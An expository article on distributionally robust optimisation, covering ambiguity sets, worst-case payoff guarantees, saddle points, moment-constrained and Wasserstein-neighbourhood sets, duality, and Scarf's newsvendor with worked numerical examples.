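# Continuous Moment Constraints and Wasserstein Neighbourhoods as Ambiguity Sets in Robust Optimisation

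## What is an ambiguity set, and what is a worst-case guarantee?

Distributionally robust optimisation is a way of making decisions when the probabilities themselves are uncertain. For example, a shop orders stock before it knows demand, and a seller posts a price before she knows what a buyer would pay. The textbook method assigns a probability to every possible outcome and picks the decision with the highest average payoff. But past sales or expert opinion may establish only an average or the rough shape of the distribution. The robust method considers every probability distribution that fits what the decision maker knows. It finds each decision's lowest average payoff across these distributions, then picks the decision for which this is highest. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility.

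Suppose a seller has one good and one possible buyer. The *state* θ is the unknown quantity that matters for the decision. Here it is the buyer's valuation, the most he would pay, in dollars. Θ is the set of all states, and a *prior* π is a probability distribution over Θ. The *payoff function* v gives the payoff of a fixed decision in each state. If the seller posts a price of p dollars, the buyer buys when θ ≥ p, so v(θ) equals p in those states and 0 otherwise. Her expected payoff under π is p times the probability that θ ≥ p.

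Suppose two market surveys disagree. According to survey A the buyer's valuation is 4 with probability 0.2, 6 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.5. Survey B puts the same three probabilities at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The seller trusts neither over the other, so her *ambiguity set* Π, the set of priors over which she takes the worst case, contains both. The *payoff guarantee* of a decision is its lowest expected payoff over that set:

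$$\inf_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[v(\theta)].$$

| Price | Expected revenue under A | Expected revenue under B | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4.80 | 5.40 | 4.80 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

If she had believed survey A alone, she would have charged 10. With both priors in the set, 6 has the highest guarantee of any posted price, which makes it *maxmin-optimal* among posted prices. (A price between two of these valuations sells exactly as often as a price equal to the higher one, but earns less.) Adding every mixture of A and B to the set does not change the guarantees, because each price's expected payoff under a mixture lies between its two figures in the table.

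The guarantee depends heavily on the size of Π, and the interesting sets lie between two extremes. If Π holds a single prior, the guarantee is the ordinary expected payoff. If it holds every prior on Θ, the guarantee is the payoff in the worst single state, so a seller who cannot rule out a valuation of zero gets a guarantee of zero from any price.

### Saddle points

The seller can guarantee slightly more than 4.80 by randomising her price. If she charges 10 with probability 3/13 and 6 otherwise, she earns 63/13 on average, about 4.85, under either survey. No pricing rule can guarantee more, because none can earn more than 63/13 on average under the mixture that gives survey A weight 12/13 and survey B weight 1/13. Under that mixture, the prices 6 and 10 both earn 63/13 on average and every other price earns less.

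The random price and the mixture form a *saddle point*: a decision and a prior in the ambiguity set, each of which is a best response to the other. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, a paper on mechanism design (the economics of designing prices, contracts and other rules for people with private information), state the condition as a pair of inequalities. Write v with a subscript for the decision it belongs to. Then the decision d̂ and the prior π̂ form a saddle point if, for every available decision d and every prior π in Π,

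$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[v_d] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[v_{\hat d}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[v_{\hat d}].$$

The left inequality makes d̂ the best decision against π̂, and the right one makes π̂ the worst prior for d̂. A saddle point is like a mountain pass, which is the highest point on the road over it and the lowest point on the ridge. Changing the decision moves along the road, and changing the prior moves along the ridge. If there is a saddle point, d̂ solves the maxmin problem, because any other decision's guarantee is at most its payoff at π̂, which is at most d̂'s payoff there, and that payoff is d̂'s guarantee. Much of the literature therefore solves worst-case problems by looking for a saddle point. However, a saddle point need not exist. There is none when the seller can choose only posted prices, since A is the worst prior for a price of 6, but the best reply to A is a price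 of 10.

### Where the idea comes from

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the worst-case rule in the paper *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945) and the book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Wald starts from an experimenter who knows only that the true distribution belongs to a given class. The risk of a decision rule is its expected loss plus the cost of experimenting, and it depends on the distribution. A minimax rule makes the largest risk in the class as small as possible. Minimising the greatest loss is the same as maximising the least payoff, with the sign reversed. Wald thought this approach reasonable when a prior over the class "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". The book also treats the problem as a zero-sum game in John von Neumann's sense, which connects it to saddle points.

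Herbert Scarf brought the rule to operations research in *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958). In the problem, a newsvendor must order stock before seeing demand, knowing only its mean and variance. Scarf found the order quantity that does best against the worst demand distribution with that mean and variance. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), most of the field regards this as its first paper. The survey credits the statistician Peter Huber with coining "distributional robustness" in 1981, for methods that withstand outliers in data, and traces the modern field to work in the 2000s on problems with known or bounded moments.

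Economists came to the rule from a puzzle about choice. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, two urns each hold 100 balls, and each ball is red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, and the mix in urn B is unknown. People tend to prefer a bet on urn A to the same bet on urn B, whichever colour wins. No single prior fits this preference, because it would have to give both red and black from urn B probabilities below one half, and the two must add up to one. A set of priors can fit it under the worst-case rule. If the share of black balls in urn B could be anything from 30 to 70 per cent, a bet on either colour with a prize of 100 has a worst-case expected value of 30, compared with 50 for urn A.

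Gilboa and Schmeidler turned this explanation into a theorem in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, circulated in 1986 and published in 1989. Most of their axioms are standard. Certainty-independence, which is new, says that someone who prefers one option to another still prefers it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with an option whose outcome does not depend on the state. Uncertainty aversion says that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin to choose which colour to back in urn B has an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. A person's preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when that person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors. The theorem derives this set from the person's preferences, but it does not show which set a seller or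 a newsvendor who wants a guarantee should choose.

### Two ways of drawing the set

One way is to fix what the decision maker knows on average. A *moment set* contains the priors under which the expectation of a given function g, possibly with several components, lies in a given set Y:

$$M(g, Y) = \{\pi : \mathbb{E}_\pi[g(\theta)] \in Y\}.$$

Setting g(θ) = θ and letting Y contain only μ fixes the mean at μ. Setting g(θ) = (θ, θ²) and letting Y contain only the pair (μ, μ² + σ²) also fixes the variance at σ². The second entry is the expected square because the variance is not the expectation of any one function chosen in advance, but once the mean is fixed, the expected square and the variance determine each other. If the decision maker has only estimates, Y can be a range, such as all means between 7 and 9. A *continuous moment set* requires g to be continuous, as it is in both examples,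 and the permitted expectations to stay away from the edge of what is attainable.

Priors in the same moment set can look very different. A prior with half its probability at a valuation of 6 and half at 10 has mean 8 and variance 4. So does a prior with probability 1/8 at 4, 3/4 at 8 and 1/8 at 12, but a price of 8 earns 4 on average under the first prior and 7 under the second. If the seller knows only the mean, her revenue can be far lower. Suppose she charges 6, and 99 per cent of the probability is at 5 and 1 per cent at 305. The mean is still 8, but she earns only 0.06 on average. Shrinking the top 1 per cent, and moving it further out to preserve the mean, brings her revenue as close to zero as one likes. Ball and Kattwinkel note that a seller who knows only the mean cannot guarantee any positive revenue. The definition of the guarantee uses an infimum because the worst case may be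 a limit that no prior in the set reaches. At a price of 6, for example, revenue can approach zero but never equal it, since a valuation that is always below 6 cannot average 8.

The other way starts from one *reference prior* π̂, often the record of past observations with equal weight on each, and takes in everything near it. "Near" needs a distance between priors. The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far probability has to travel to turn one prior into the other. Kuhn and colleagues describe the two priors as piles of sand. A transport plan γ specifies how much sand goes from each place to each other place. Formally it is a joint distribution of a starting state θ and a final state θ′, with one prior as the distribution of θ and the other as the distribution of θ′. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

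$$W(\pi, \pi') = \inf_{\gamma} \mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\,|\theta - \theta'|\,\big].$$

For states that are not numbers, any distance on Θ can replace |θ − θ′|. To get the Wasserstein distance of order p > 1, we raise this distance to the power p before averaging and take the pth root afterwards. "Wasserstein distance" without a stated order means order 1.

In a small example, π has half its probability at 6 and half at 10, and π′ has a quarter at 6 and three quarters at 9. One plan leaves a quarter at 6, moves the other quarter from 6 to 9, and moves the half at 10 to 9. The average distance moved is ¼ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 1.25. No plan has a smaller average, which can be shown using a function f with f(6) = 0, f(9) = 3 and f(10) = 2. The values of f at any two of these locations differ by no more than the distance between them, so a plan can raise the average of f by at most the average distance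 it moves probability. The average of f is 1 under π and 2.25 under π′, so every plan has an average distance of at least 1.25, and W(π, π′) = 1.25. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the general form of this argument, equates the Wasserstein distance with the largest gap in expectations that any such function can produce.

The *Wasserstein ball* of radius r around π̂ is the set of priors π with W(π, π̂) ≤ r. In the example, a ball around π contains π′ once the radius reaches 1.25. The centre can also be a set C of priors. The *Wasserstein neighbourhood* of C then contains every prior whose distance to C is at most r, where the distance to C is the infimum of the distances to its members. Moment sets have no equivalent of the radius, which reduces the ball to π̂ alone when r = 0. A moment set that fixes the mean and variance exactly still contains every prior with those two values, whatever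 its shape.

### When two priors are close

If one prior puts all its probability on a valuation of 10.23 and another puts it all on 10.24, the Wasserstein distance between them is 0.01, because all the probability moves by one cent. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two priors assign to the same event. Here it is 1, the maximum, because the event "the valuation is exactly 10.24" has probability 0 under the first prior and 1 under the second. It would also be 1 for valuations of 10 and 10,000. Ball and Kattwinkel use the valuations 10.23 and 10.24 to argue that nobody can confidently choose between priors that differ only by a shift of probability between nearby states.

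The *weak topology* treats priors as close when they put their probability in nearly the same places. Priors π₁, π₂, … converge weakly to π if the expectation of h under πₙ tends to its expectation under π for every bounded, continuous function h. Because h is continuous, moving probability a very short distance barely changes its expectation. The point masses at 9.9, 9.99, 9.999 and so on therefore converge weakly to the point mass at 10, although each is at total variation distance 1 from it.

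Convergence in Wasserstein distance is the same as weak convergence when the distances between states are bounded, but it is a stronger condition on an unbounded state space. Suppose the nth prior puts probability 1 − 1/n on 10 and 1/n on 10 + n. As n grows, these priors converge to the point mass at 10 both weakly and in total variation, but their Wasserstein distance from it remains 1/n × n = 1, and their means remain at 11. Kuhn and colleagues give the general rule that convergence in Wasserstein distance is equivalent to weak convergence together with convergence of the average distance from a fixed point.

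How much harm a small error in a prior can do depends on how closeness is measured. If two priors are at total variation distance t, the expected revenue from a price p differs between them by at most p × t, so a small error changes revenue only slightly. Under weak closeness, a small error can eliminate the revenue entirely. For example, a prior certain that the valuation is 10.24 is weakly close to one certain that it is 10.23, but a seller who charges 10.24 earns 10.24 under the first and nothing under the second.

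The trouble there is the jump in the payoff function, and semicontinuity describes which way a function can jump. A function is *lower semicontinuous* at a point if its values nearby cannot be much lower than its value at the point itself, and *upper semicontinuous* if they cannot be much higher. A continuous function is both. The revenue from a posted price p jumps from 0 to p at θ = p. Because the buyer buys when his valuation exactly equals the price, revenue at that point is p and falls to 0 if the valuation is slightly lower, so it is upper semicontinuous there but not lower semicontinuous. If he bought only when his valuation exceeded the price, revenue at that point would be 0, and it would be lower semicontinuous instead.

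These properties pass from payoffs to expected payoffs. If v is lower semicontinuous everywhere and bounded below, then priors that converge weakly to π cannot have expected payoffs that stay well below the one at π. For a seller who posts a price, v is not lower semicontinuous. If her prior has an atom (positive probability on a single state) exactly at her price, then priors that converge weakly to it can have expected payoffs that stay well below the one at her prior.

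So an ambiguity set raises two questions. The first is how high a guarantee it yields, from which decision and against which priors. The second is what happens to that guarantee when the true prior lies just outside the set. The first question would be enough if the decision maker could trust the boundary of the set, but Ball and Kattwinkel doubt that she can, since forming an exact set of priors may be as hard as forming an exact prior. They call a guarantee *robust* if the expected payoff still approximately meets it at every prior close to the ambiguity set in the weak topology. Suppose the seller's set contains only the point mass at 10.24 and she charges 10.24. Her guarantee is the full price, but it is not robust, because she sells nothing if the true prior is a point mass at 10.23.

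## How is the worst case under moment constraints found?

A shop may know that demand for a product averages 100 units, with a standard deviation of 30. Infinitely many priors fit those two numbers, too many to check one at a time. Duality, a tool from linear programming, replaces the search over priors with a search over a handful of coefficients. The standard examples minimise a cost, so the worst prior for a fixed decision is the one with the highest expected value of c(θ), the decision's cost in state θ.

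### A linear programme over distributions

Let g have m components, and suppose the decision maker knows their expectations exactly, so that Y contains a single point b = (b₁, …, bₘ). The worst case is the value of the *generalised moment problem*:

$$\sup_{\pi \ge 0} \int c \, d\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \int d\pi = 1, \quad \int g_i \, d\pi = b_i \;\; (i = 1, \dots, m).$$

The objective and the constraints are linear in π. With finitely many states, π is a list of probabilities, and the problem is an ordinary linear programme with one variable per state. If demand can take any value in an interval, there are infinitely many variables but still only m + 1 constraints.

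Now suppose that some coefficients λ₀ and λ = (λ₁, …, λₘ) satisfy λ₀ + λ·g(θ) ≥ c(θ) in every state. Taking expectations of both sides shows that the expected cost is at most λ₀ + λ·b under every prior in the set. This ceiling does not depend on π. The dual problem looks for the lowest ceiling of this kind:

$$\inf_{\lambda_0, \lambda} \; \lambda_0 + \lambda \cdot b \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lambda_0 + \lambda \cdot g(\theta) \ge c(\theta) \;\text{ for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

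If a market sells a contract paying gᵢ(θ) at price bᵢ for each i, and another that always pays 1 at price 1, the dual value is the price of the cheapest portfolio that covers the cost for every θ. If Y contains more than one b, the portfolio is priced at the least favourable b in Y, so the objective becomes λ₀ plus the largest value of λ·b over Y.

Markov's inequality is the simplest case. Suppose the shop knows only that mean demand is 100 and wants to bound the probability that demand is 400 or more. The cost c is 1 when θ ≥ 400 and 0 otherwise. The line θ/400 lies on or above c at every non-negative demand, and its expectation is 100/400, so the probability is at most 1/4. This bound is tight, because a demand of 400 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 3/4 has mean 100 and reaches it. The line touches c at 0 and 400, the same two values this demand takes. In general, when a prior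 attains the ceiling, the gap between λ₀ + λ·g and c has expectation zero. Since the gap is never negative, all the probability must be where the two functions touch. Many moment problems can therefore be solved by guessing the touching points.

### When the two values agree

The lowest ceiling is never below the worst case, but it can be above. Suppose the mean is 100 and the variance is 0, so that the set contains only the point mass at 100, and suppose the cost c is 0 when demand is 100 and 1 otherwise. The worst expected cost is then 0. But parabolas are continuous, so any parabola that is at least 1 at every other demand is also at least 1 at 100, and the lowest ceiling is 1.

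The problem arises because a variance of zero lies at the edge of what is attainable. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the two values agree if Y is convex and compact and contains a point in the relative interior of the set of attainable expectations, and if no prior with finite moments has an expected cost of minus infinity. When the mean and variance are known, the condition on Y only requires the variance to be positive.

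In higher dimensions the condition can be hard to check, because the set of attainable moments rarely has an explicit description. Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2021), in *Mathematical Foundations of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization*, warn that the usual test is tedious and easy to misread. For problems built from convex functions, they replace it with a Slater condition, which requires a point that satisfies every nonlinear constraint with strict inequality. We can look for such a point by solving a convex optimisation problem. Whether one exists depends on how we write the constraints. For example, the set containing only 0 has a Slater point if we describe it by x = 0, but none if we describe it by x² ≤ 0.

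### Why m + 1 atoms are enough

Markov's inequality had one moment constraint and a worst prior with two atoms. In general, m constraints need at most m + 1. To see why, take a prior with atoms θ₁, …, θₖ, where k is at least m + 2, and look for changes d₁, …, dₖ to their probabilities that preserve the total and all m expectations:

$$\sum_j d_j = 0, \qquad \sum_j d_j \, g_i(\theta_j) = 0 \;\; (i = 1, \dots, m).$$

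These are m + 1 linear equations in at least m + 2 unknowns, so they have a nonzero solution. Adding t times this solution to the probabilities changes the expected cost in proportion to t, so the cost does not fall for at least one sign of t. We move t in that direction until some probability reaches zero, which removes an atom, and repeat until at most m + 1 atoms are left.

A prior such as the normal distribution has no atoms to remove, but a theorem that Richter published in 1957 covers this case. *The Early History of Moment Problems and Non-Negative Polynomials with Gaps* (2023) states that if n measurable functions have finite integrals under some measure, then a measure with at most n atoms gives all of them the same integrals. Applying this to the constant function 1, the m components of g, and c gives a prior with at most m + 2 atoms and the same expected cost. The shifting argument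 then reduces the number of atoms to at most m + 1. If no prior attains the supremum, priors with at most m + 1 atoms still have expected costs arbitrarily close to it.

Optimisation papers usually call this the Richter–Rogosinski theorem. According to *Linear Operators on Polynomials and K-Positivity Preserver* (2026), Richter and Rogosinski proved the general case at almost the same time, and Richter's priority is easy to miss because his paper seems at first to treat only one dimension.

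Two constraints sometimes require three atoms. By Chebyshev's inequality, demand with mean 100 and standard deviation 30 differs from its mean by 60 or more with probability at most 1/4. The distribution that puts probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8 on demands of 40, 100 and 160 attains this bound, while a distribution with only two atoms can reach at most 1/5.

### The one-sided Chebyshev bound

A shop worried about running out cares only about high demand. How likely can demand be to exceed its mean by t or more, for some t > 0? Write z = θ − μ, so that z has mean 0 and variance σ². The cost is 1 when z ≥ t and 0 otherwise. With the mean and variance known, λ₀ + λ·g is a parabola, and it has to be non-negative everywhere and at least 1 from t onwards. A natural candidate touches zero at some point −s to the left of the mean and equals 1 at t:

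$$\left(\frac{z+s}{t+s}\right)^2, \qquad \text{with expectation} \qquad \frac{\sigma^2 + s^2}{(t+s)^2}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = σ²/t, and the bound becomes

$$\Pr(\theta \ge \mu + t) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + t^2}.$$

This is Cantelli's inequality. The bound is exact because a prior with mean 0 and variance σ² attains it. This prior puts probability σ²/(σ² + t²) on z = t and the rest on z = −σ²/t, the two touching points.

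For the shop, the chance that demand is 160 or more is at most 900/4500 = 1/5. The distribution that attains this bound puts probability 0.2 on a demand of 160 and 0.8 on a demand of 85. Under a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, the chance would be about 2.3 per cent. Kuhn and colleagues give Marshall and Olkin's version for several dimensions, in which the probability that the state lies in a closed convex set is at most 1/(1 + Δ²). Here Δ is the distance from the mean to the set after rescaling the states so that their covariance matrix is the identity.

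### Scarf's newsvendor

Suppose the shop buys the product for 1 and sells it for 5, and leftovers are worthless. Each unit short costs 4 in lost profit and each unit over costs 1. If the shop orders q units, its cost is

$$c(\theta) = 4\max(\theta - q, 0) + \max(q - \theta, 0) = (q - \theta) + 5\max(\theta - q, 0).$$

The term q − θ has expectation q − 100 under every prior in the set, so the worst prior is the one with the largest expected shortage. Again we need a parabola, this time above the function max(θ − q, 0). For any r > 0, consider

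$$\frac{(\theta - q + r)^2}{4r}.$$

It is never negative, and it exceeds θ − q by (θ − q − r)²/4r, so it lies above the shortage in every state. It touches the shortage at q − r and q + r. Its expectation is (σ² + (μ − q + r)²)/4r, which is smallest when r = √(σ² + (q − μ)²). That gives Scarf's bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\max(\theta - q, 0)] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\sigma^2 + (q-\mu)^2} - (q - \mu)\right).$$

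A two-point prior attains the bound. It puts probability ½(1 − (q − μ)/r) on q + r and the rest on q − r, which gives it the right mean and variance.

With x = q − 100, the worst-case expected cost of an order is therefore 2.5√(900 + x²) − 1.5x. Its derivative is zero when x/√(900 + x²) = 0.6, which gives x = 22.5. The shop should order 122.5 units, and its worst-case expected cost is 2.5 × 37.5 − 1.5 × 22.5 = 60. The worst-case demand distribution is 85 with probability 0.8 and 160 with probability 0.2, which also attained Cantelli's bound at 160. The order differs from demand by 37.5 units in both cases, so shortages add 0.2 × 4 × 37.5 = 30 to the expected cost and leftovers add 0.8 × 37.5 = 30.

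For a cost of u per unit short and o per unit over, the same steps give

$$q^* = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{u}{o}} - \sqrt{\frac{o}{u}}\right), \qquad \text{worst-case expected cost} = \sigma\sqrt{uo}.$$

Here the order is 100 + 0.75 × 30 = 122.5, and the worst-case expected cost is 30 × √(4 × 1) = 60. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) points out that the order is above mean demand exactly when a shortage costs more than a surplus. The shop's profit is 4θ − c(θ), so its guaranteed expected profit is 400 − 60 = 340.

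| Order | Worst demand | Worst-case expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 (probability 0.1) or 110 (0.9) | 185 |
| 100 | 70 (0.5) or 130 (0.5) | 75 |
| 122.5 | 85 (0.8) or 160 (0.2) | 60 |
| 140 | 90 (0.9) or 190 (0.1) | 65 |

The worst demand changes with the order. At the optimum, the order and its worst demand form a saddle point. If demand is 85 or 160 with these probabilities, every order from 85 to 160 has an expected cost of 60, and no order outside that range has a lower expected cost. But 122.5 is the only order whose expected cost stays at or below 60 for every prior in the set.

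Very small orders need a correction, because q − r would be a negative demand. *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (Das, Dhara and Natarajan, 2018) gives the complete formula. For the shop, the worst demand for any order below 54.5 is either 0 or 109. Under this formula, the best order is zero when the *critical ratio*, u/(u + o), is below σ²/(μ² + σ²), which is about 8 per cent here. The shop's critical ratio is 80 per cent, so its order does not change.

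### Allowing for errors in the moments

The calculation treats the mean and variance as known, though a shop would normally estimate them. *A note on compact and σ-compact subsets of probability measures* (2023) proves that Scarf's rule remains optimal when the mean is known only to lie in an interval and the variance has only an upper bound. The shop's expected profit is worst at the lowest mean and the largest variance, so those values go in the formula.

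Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, work with many uncertain quantities at once, such as the returns on several assets. Given an estimated mean vector μ̂ and an estimated covariance matrix Σ̂, their ambiguity set contains every prior that satisfies

$$(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta] - \hat\mu)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta] - \hat\mu) \le \gamma_1, \qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(\theta - \hat\mu)(\theta - \hat\mu)^\top\big] \preceq \gamma_2 \hat\Sigma.$$

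The first condition requires the true mean to lie inside an ellipsoid around the estimate. The symbol ⪯ in the second condition means that the right side minus the left is *positive semidefinite* (has no negative eigenvalues). So for any portfolio of the uncertain quantities, the expected squared deviation from its estimated mean is at most γ₂ times its estimated variance. Larger values of γ₁ and γ₂ allow for larger estimation errors, and samples can be used to choose them.

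For one product with μ̂ = 100, σ̂ = 30, γ₁ = 0.01 and γ₂ = 1.21, the mean can be anything from 97 to 103, and the root-mean-square deviation from 100 is at most 33. The worst priors have mean 97 and variance 1089 − 9 = 1080. Scarf's formula gives an order of about 121.6, almost the same as before, but the profit guarantee drops from 340 to about 322.

With several uncertain quantities there is usually no such formula, and the dual still has one constraint for every state. Semidefinite programming can often deal with this. Suppose that the cost is the maximum of K affine functions of θ, as the newsvendor's is with K = 2, and that θ can be any vector. The quadratic function in the dual lies above the cost if it lies above each of the K pieces, so we need K differences to be non-negative everywhere. For a quadratic function this is a condition on a single matrix:

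$$\alpha + \beta^\top\theta + \theta^\top \Lambda \theta \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } \theta \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \begin{pmatrix} \alpha & \beta^\top/2 \\ \beta/2 & \Lambda \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

K matrix conditions thus replace infinitely many constraints. A problem with a linear objective and such conditions is a *semidefinite programme*, which standard software solves efficiently. If the decision enters each affine piece linearly, the same programme can also choose the decision.

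The equivalence fails when θ is restricted, for example because demands cannot be negative. Checking whether a general quadratic function is non-negative on all non-negative vectors is NP-hard. Delage and Ye's set avoids this problem because it limits the spread only from above. The matrix Λ in its dual is then always positive semidefinite, so each difference is a convex quadratic function, which is easy to minimise over a polyhedron. However, the set also contains priors with no spread, so the worst case ignores any benefit a decision gains from variability.

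Semidefinite programmes also handle higher moments. Das and colleagues report that these programmes compute the worst case for a single demand with any number of known integer moments, whereas the closed formulas for three and four moments already involve roots of cubic and quartic equations. For problems with several variables and polynomial costs and constraints, Nie, Yang and colleagues (2021) use a sequence of semidefinite relaxations that converges to the answer under certain assumptions.

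### Are two-point demands worth planning for?

No real product sells exactly 85 units on four days out of five and 160 on the fifth. Wang, Glynn and Ye, quoted by Das and colleagues, object that "the worst-case distribution for a decision is often unrealistic". They worry that a decision protected against such scenarios does badly in more likely ones. Kuhn and colleagues agree that moment sets always include implausible distributions that a good sales record could rule out, and give this as a reason to build sets around a reference distribution instead.

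An implausible worst case harms some decisions more than others. If the shop's demand is normal, the best order of 125.2 has an expected cost of 42.0, and ordering 122.5 raises this only to 42.2. Scarf noticed similarly close results for critical ratios between 0.05 and 0.95. Wang, Glynn and Ye found larger differences with exponential demand. If mean demand is 50 and shortages and leftovers cost the same, Scarf's rule orders 50 units when the best order is about 35, which raises the expected cost about 6 per cent above the minimum.

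One reply is to add what is known about the shape of the distribution. Popescu did this for symmetry and for *unimodality*, which means that the density rises to a single peak and then falls. Suppose the shop knows that demand is unimodal with its peak at the mean. Such a distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions that each have one end at the peak, so uniform distributions can replace atoms in the calculation. A uniform distribution between 100 and a point at distance x, on either side, contributes x²/3 to the variance and has a share 1 − 60/x of its probability at least 60 away from the mean. The ratio of this share to the variance contribution is largest at x = 90. The worst demand distribution therefore spreads one third of its probability evenly between 10 and 190 and puts the rest at exactly 100. The worst-case chance of being 60 or more away from the mean falls from 1/4 to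 1/9.

The assumed shape may be wrong. A shop with steady customers and an occasional bulk buyer may well have demand with two peaks, and a guarantee computed for unimodal demand does not apply to it. Shape constraints also make the worst case harder to calculate. Das and colleagues note that problems with these constraints generally have no closed-form solution and need semidefinite or other conic programmes.

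Das and colleagues defend Scarf's order in another way, by finding a single, less artificial demand for which it is also optimal. If demand has distribution function F, the expected shortage is a convex, decreasing function of q with slope F(q) − 1. Scarf's worst-case shortage is also convex and decreasing, so it equals the expected shortage under some distribution F\*, and its slope reveals which one:

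$$F^*(q) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{q - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + (q-\mu)^2}}\right).$$

This is a Student t-distribution with two degrees of freedom. For demand that cannot be negative, the formula holds from 54.5 upwards, and F\* puts the remaining 8.3 per cent of its probability at zero. A newsvendor who knows the distribution orders the quantity at which F equals the critical ratio, and indeed F\*(122.5) = 0.8. Every order has the same expected cost under F\* as under the worst-case distribution for that order. Earlier authors had observed this for Scarf's model, and Das and colleagues extend it to sets that fix the mean and the expectation of θ to some power α > 1. The matching distribution then has a heavy tail, where the probability of demand above w falls roughly like w to the power −α.

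However, F\* has infinite variance, so it is not in the ambiguity set, and a shop that knows its variance is 900 can rule it out. The defence will appeal mainly to someone who suspects that extreme demands are more common than the estimated variance suggests, and there is evidence for that suspicion. Das and colleagues cite a study of Amazon book sales that found a tail exponent of about 1.2, which implies a finite mean but an infinite variance. In their own experiments, mixing even a little heavy-tailed demand into exponential or lognormal demand made the robust order beat the order that was optimal for the original demand.

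When demand has no heavy tail, this protection can be expensive. If a shortage costs 999 times as much as a surplus, Scarf's rule gives an order of 574 units for a demand with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, while the best order for a normal demand is 193. Fixing a higher moment instead of the variance can lower the order. For a lognormal demand with mean and standard deviation both 50, at a critical ratio of 0.99998, the best order is about 1,080 units. Scarf's rule gives about 5,640, but Das and colleagues compute an order of only 1,390 when the planner knows the mean and the fifth moment. A fifth moment is hard to estimate because it depends mostly on rare, very large demands that a sales record may not contain.

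## How is the worst case in a Wasserstein neighbourhood found?

A shop with good records of its past sales knows more than a few moments of the distribution. It can use those records, or a distribution fitted to them, as the reference prior π̂ and plan for every prior within Wasserstein distance r of it. Duality again makes the search for the worst prior manageable, and for this ball there is only one coefficient to find.

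### A price for moving probability

Let h(θ) be the cost of a fixed decision in state θ, and let d be the distance between states. For r > 0, under mild conditions,

$$\sup_{W(\pi, \hat\pi) \le r} \mathbb{E}_\pi[h(\theta)] \;=\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda r + \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \hat\pi}\Big[\sup_{z \in \Theta} \big(h(z) - \lambda\, d(z, \xi)\big)\Big] \Big\}.$$

The worst case is the one an opponent would reach by starting from π̂ and moving probability to raise the shop's expected cost as much as possible, when the average distance he moves it cannot exceed r. If we replace this limit with a penalty of λ per unit of distance, he can treat each starting state ξ separately, sending its probability to the state z where the cost minus the penalty is highest. If λ is too low, he moves probability farther than the limit allows, and if it is too high, he stops short of the limit. At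 the minimising λ he can move it exactly r on average, unless the ball is so large that he can move everything to the costliest state without reaching the limit. In that case λ is zero.

The right side is never too small. Take any λ ≥ 0 and any transport plan γ that turns π̂ into π with an average distance of at most r. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[h] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\gamma[h(z)] + \lambda\big(r - \mathbb{E}_\gamma[d(z,\xi)]\big) \;=\; \lambda r + \mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[h(z) - \lambda\, d(z,\xi)\big],$$

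and taking the supremum over z inside the last expectation can only raise it. Equality takes more work. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, prove it by building priors that come as close to the ceiling as one likes. The slope of the right side in λ is r minus the average distance the opponent moves at that price. This slope changes sign at the minimum, so a mixture of his shortest and longest best moves spends exactly r.

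*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) notes that the worst case is a concave function of the radius and that the optimal multiplier λ is a supergradient of this function. Enlarging the radius by s therefore raises the worst case by at most λs.

For a payoff function v, setting h = −v gives the payoff guarantee:

$$\inf_{W(\pi, \hat\pi) \le r} \mathbb{E}_\pi[v(\theta)] \;=\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ -\lambda r + \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \hat\pi}\Big[\inf_{z \in \Theta} \big(v(z) + \lambda\, d(z, \xi)\big)\Big] \Big\}.$$

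### What the proofs assume

According to Kuhn and colleagues, early work on such balls required a finite number of states. Three papers that first appeared in 2015 and 2016 did much to remove this restriction. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, take N equally weighted observations as the reference prior and use the order-1 distance. They assume the states form a closed convex set and the cost, like the newsvendor's, is the largest of finitely many concave functions.

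Under these assumptions the dual becomes a finite convex programme. It is a linear programme if the cost is piecewise linear and the distance between two states is the sum, or the maximum, of the differences in their coordinates. Earlier methods relied on non-convex searches that could miss the optimum. Because the dual is a minimisation over λ, the shop can often find λ and its best orders in a single minimisation.

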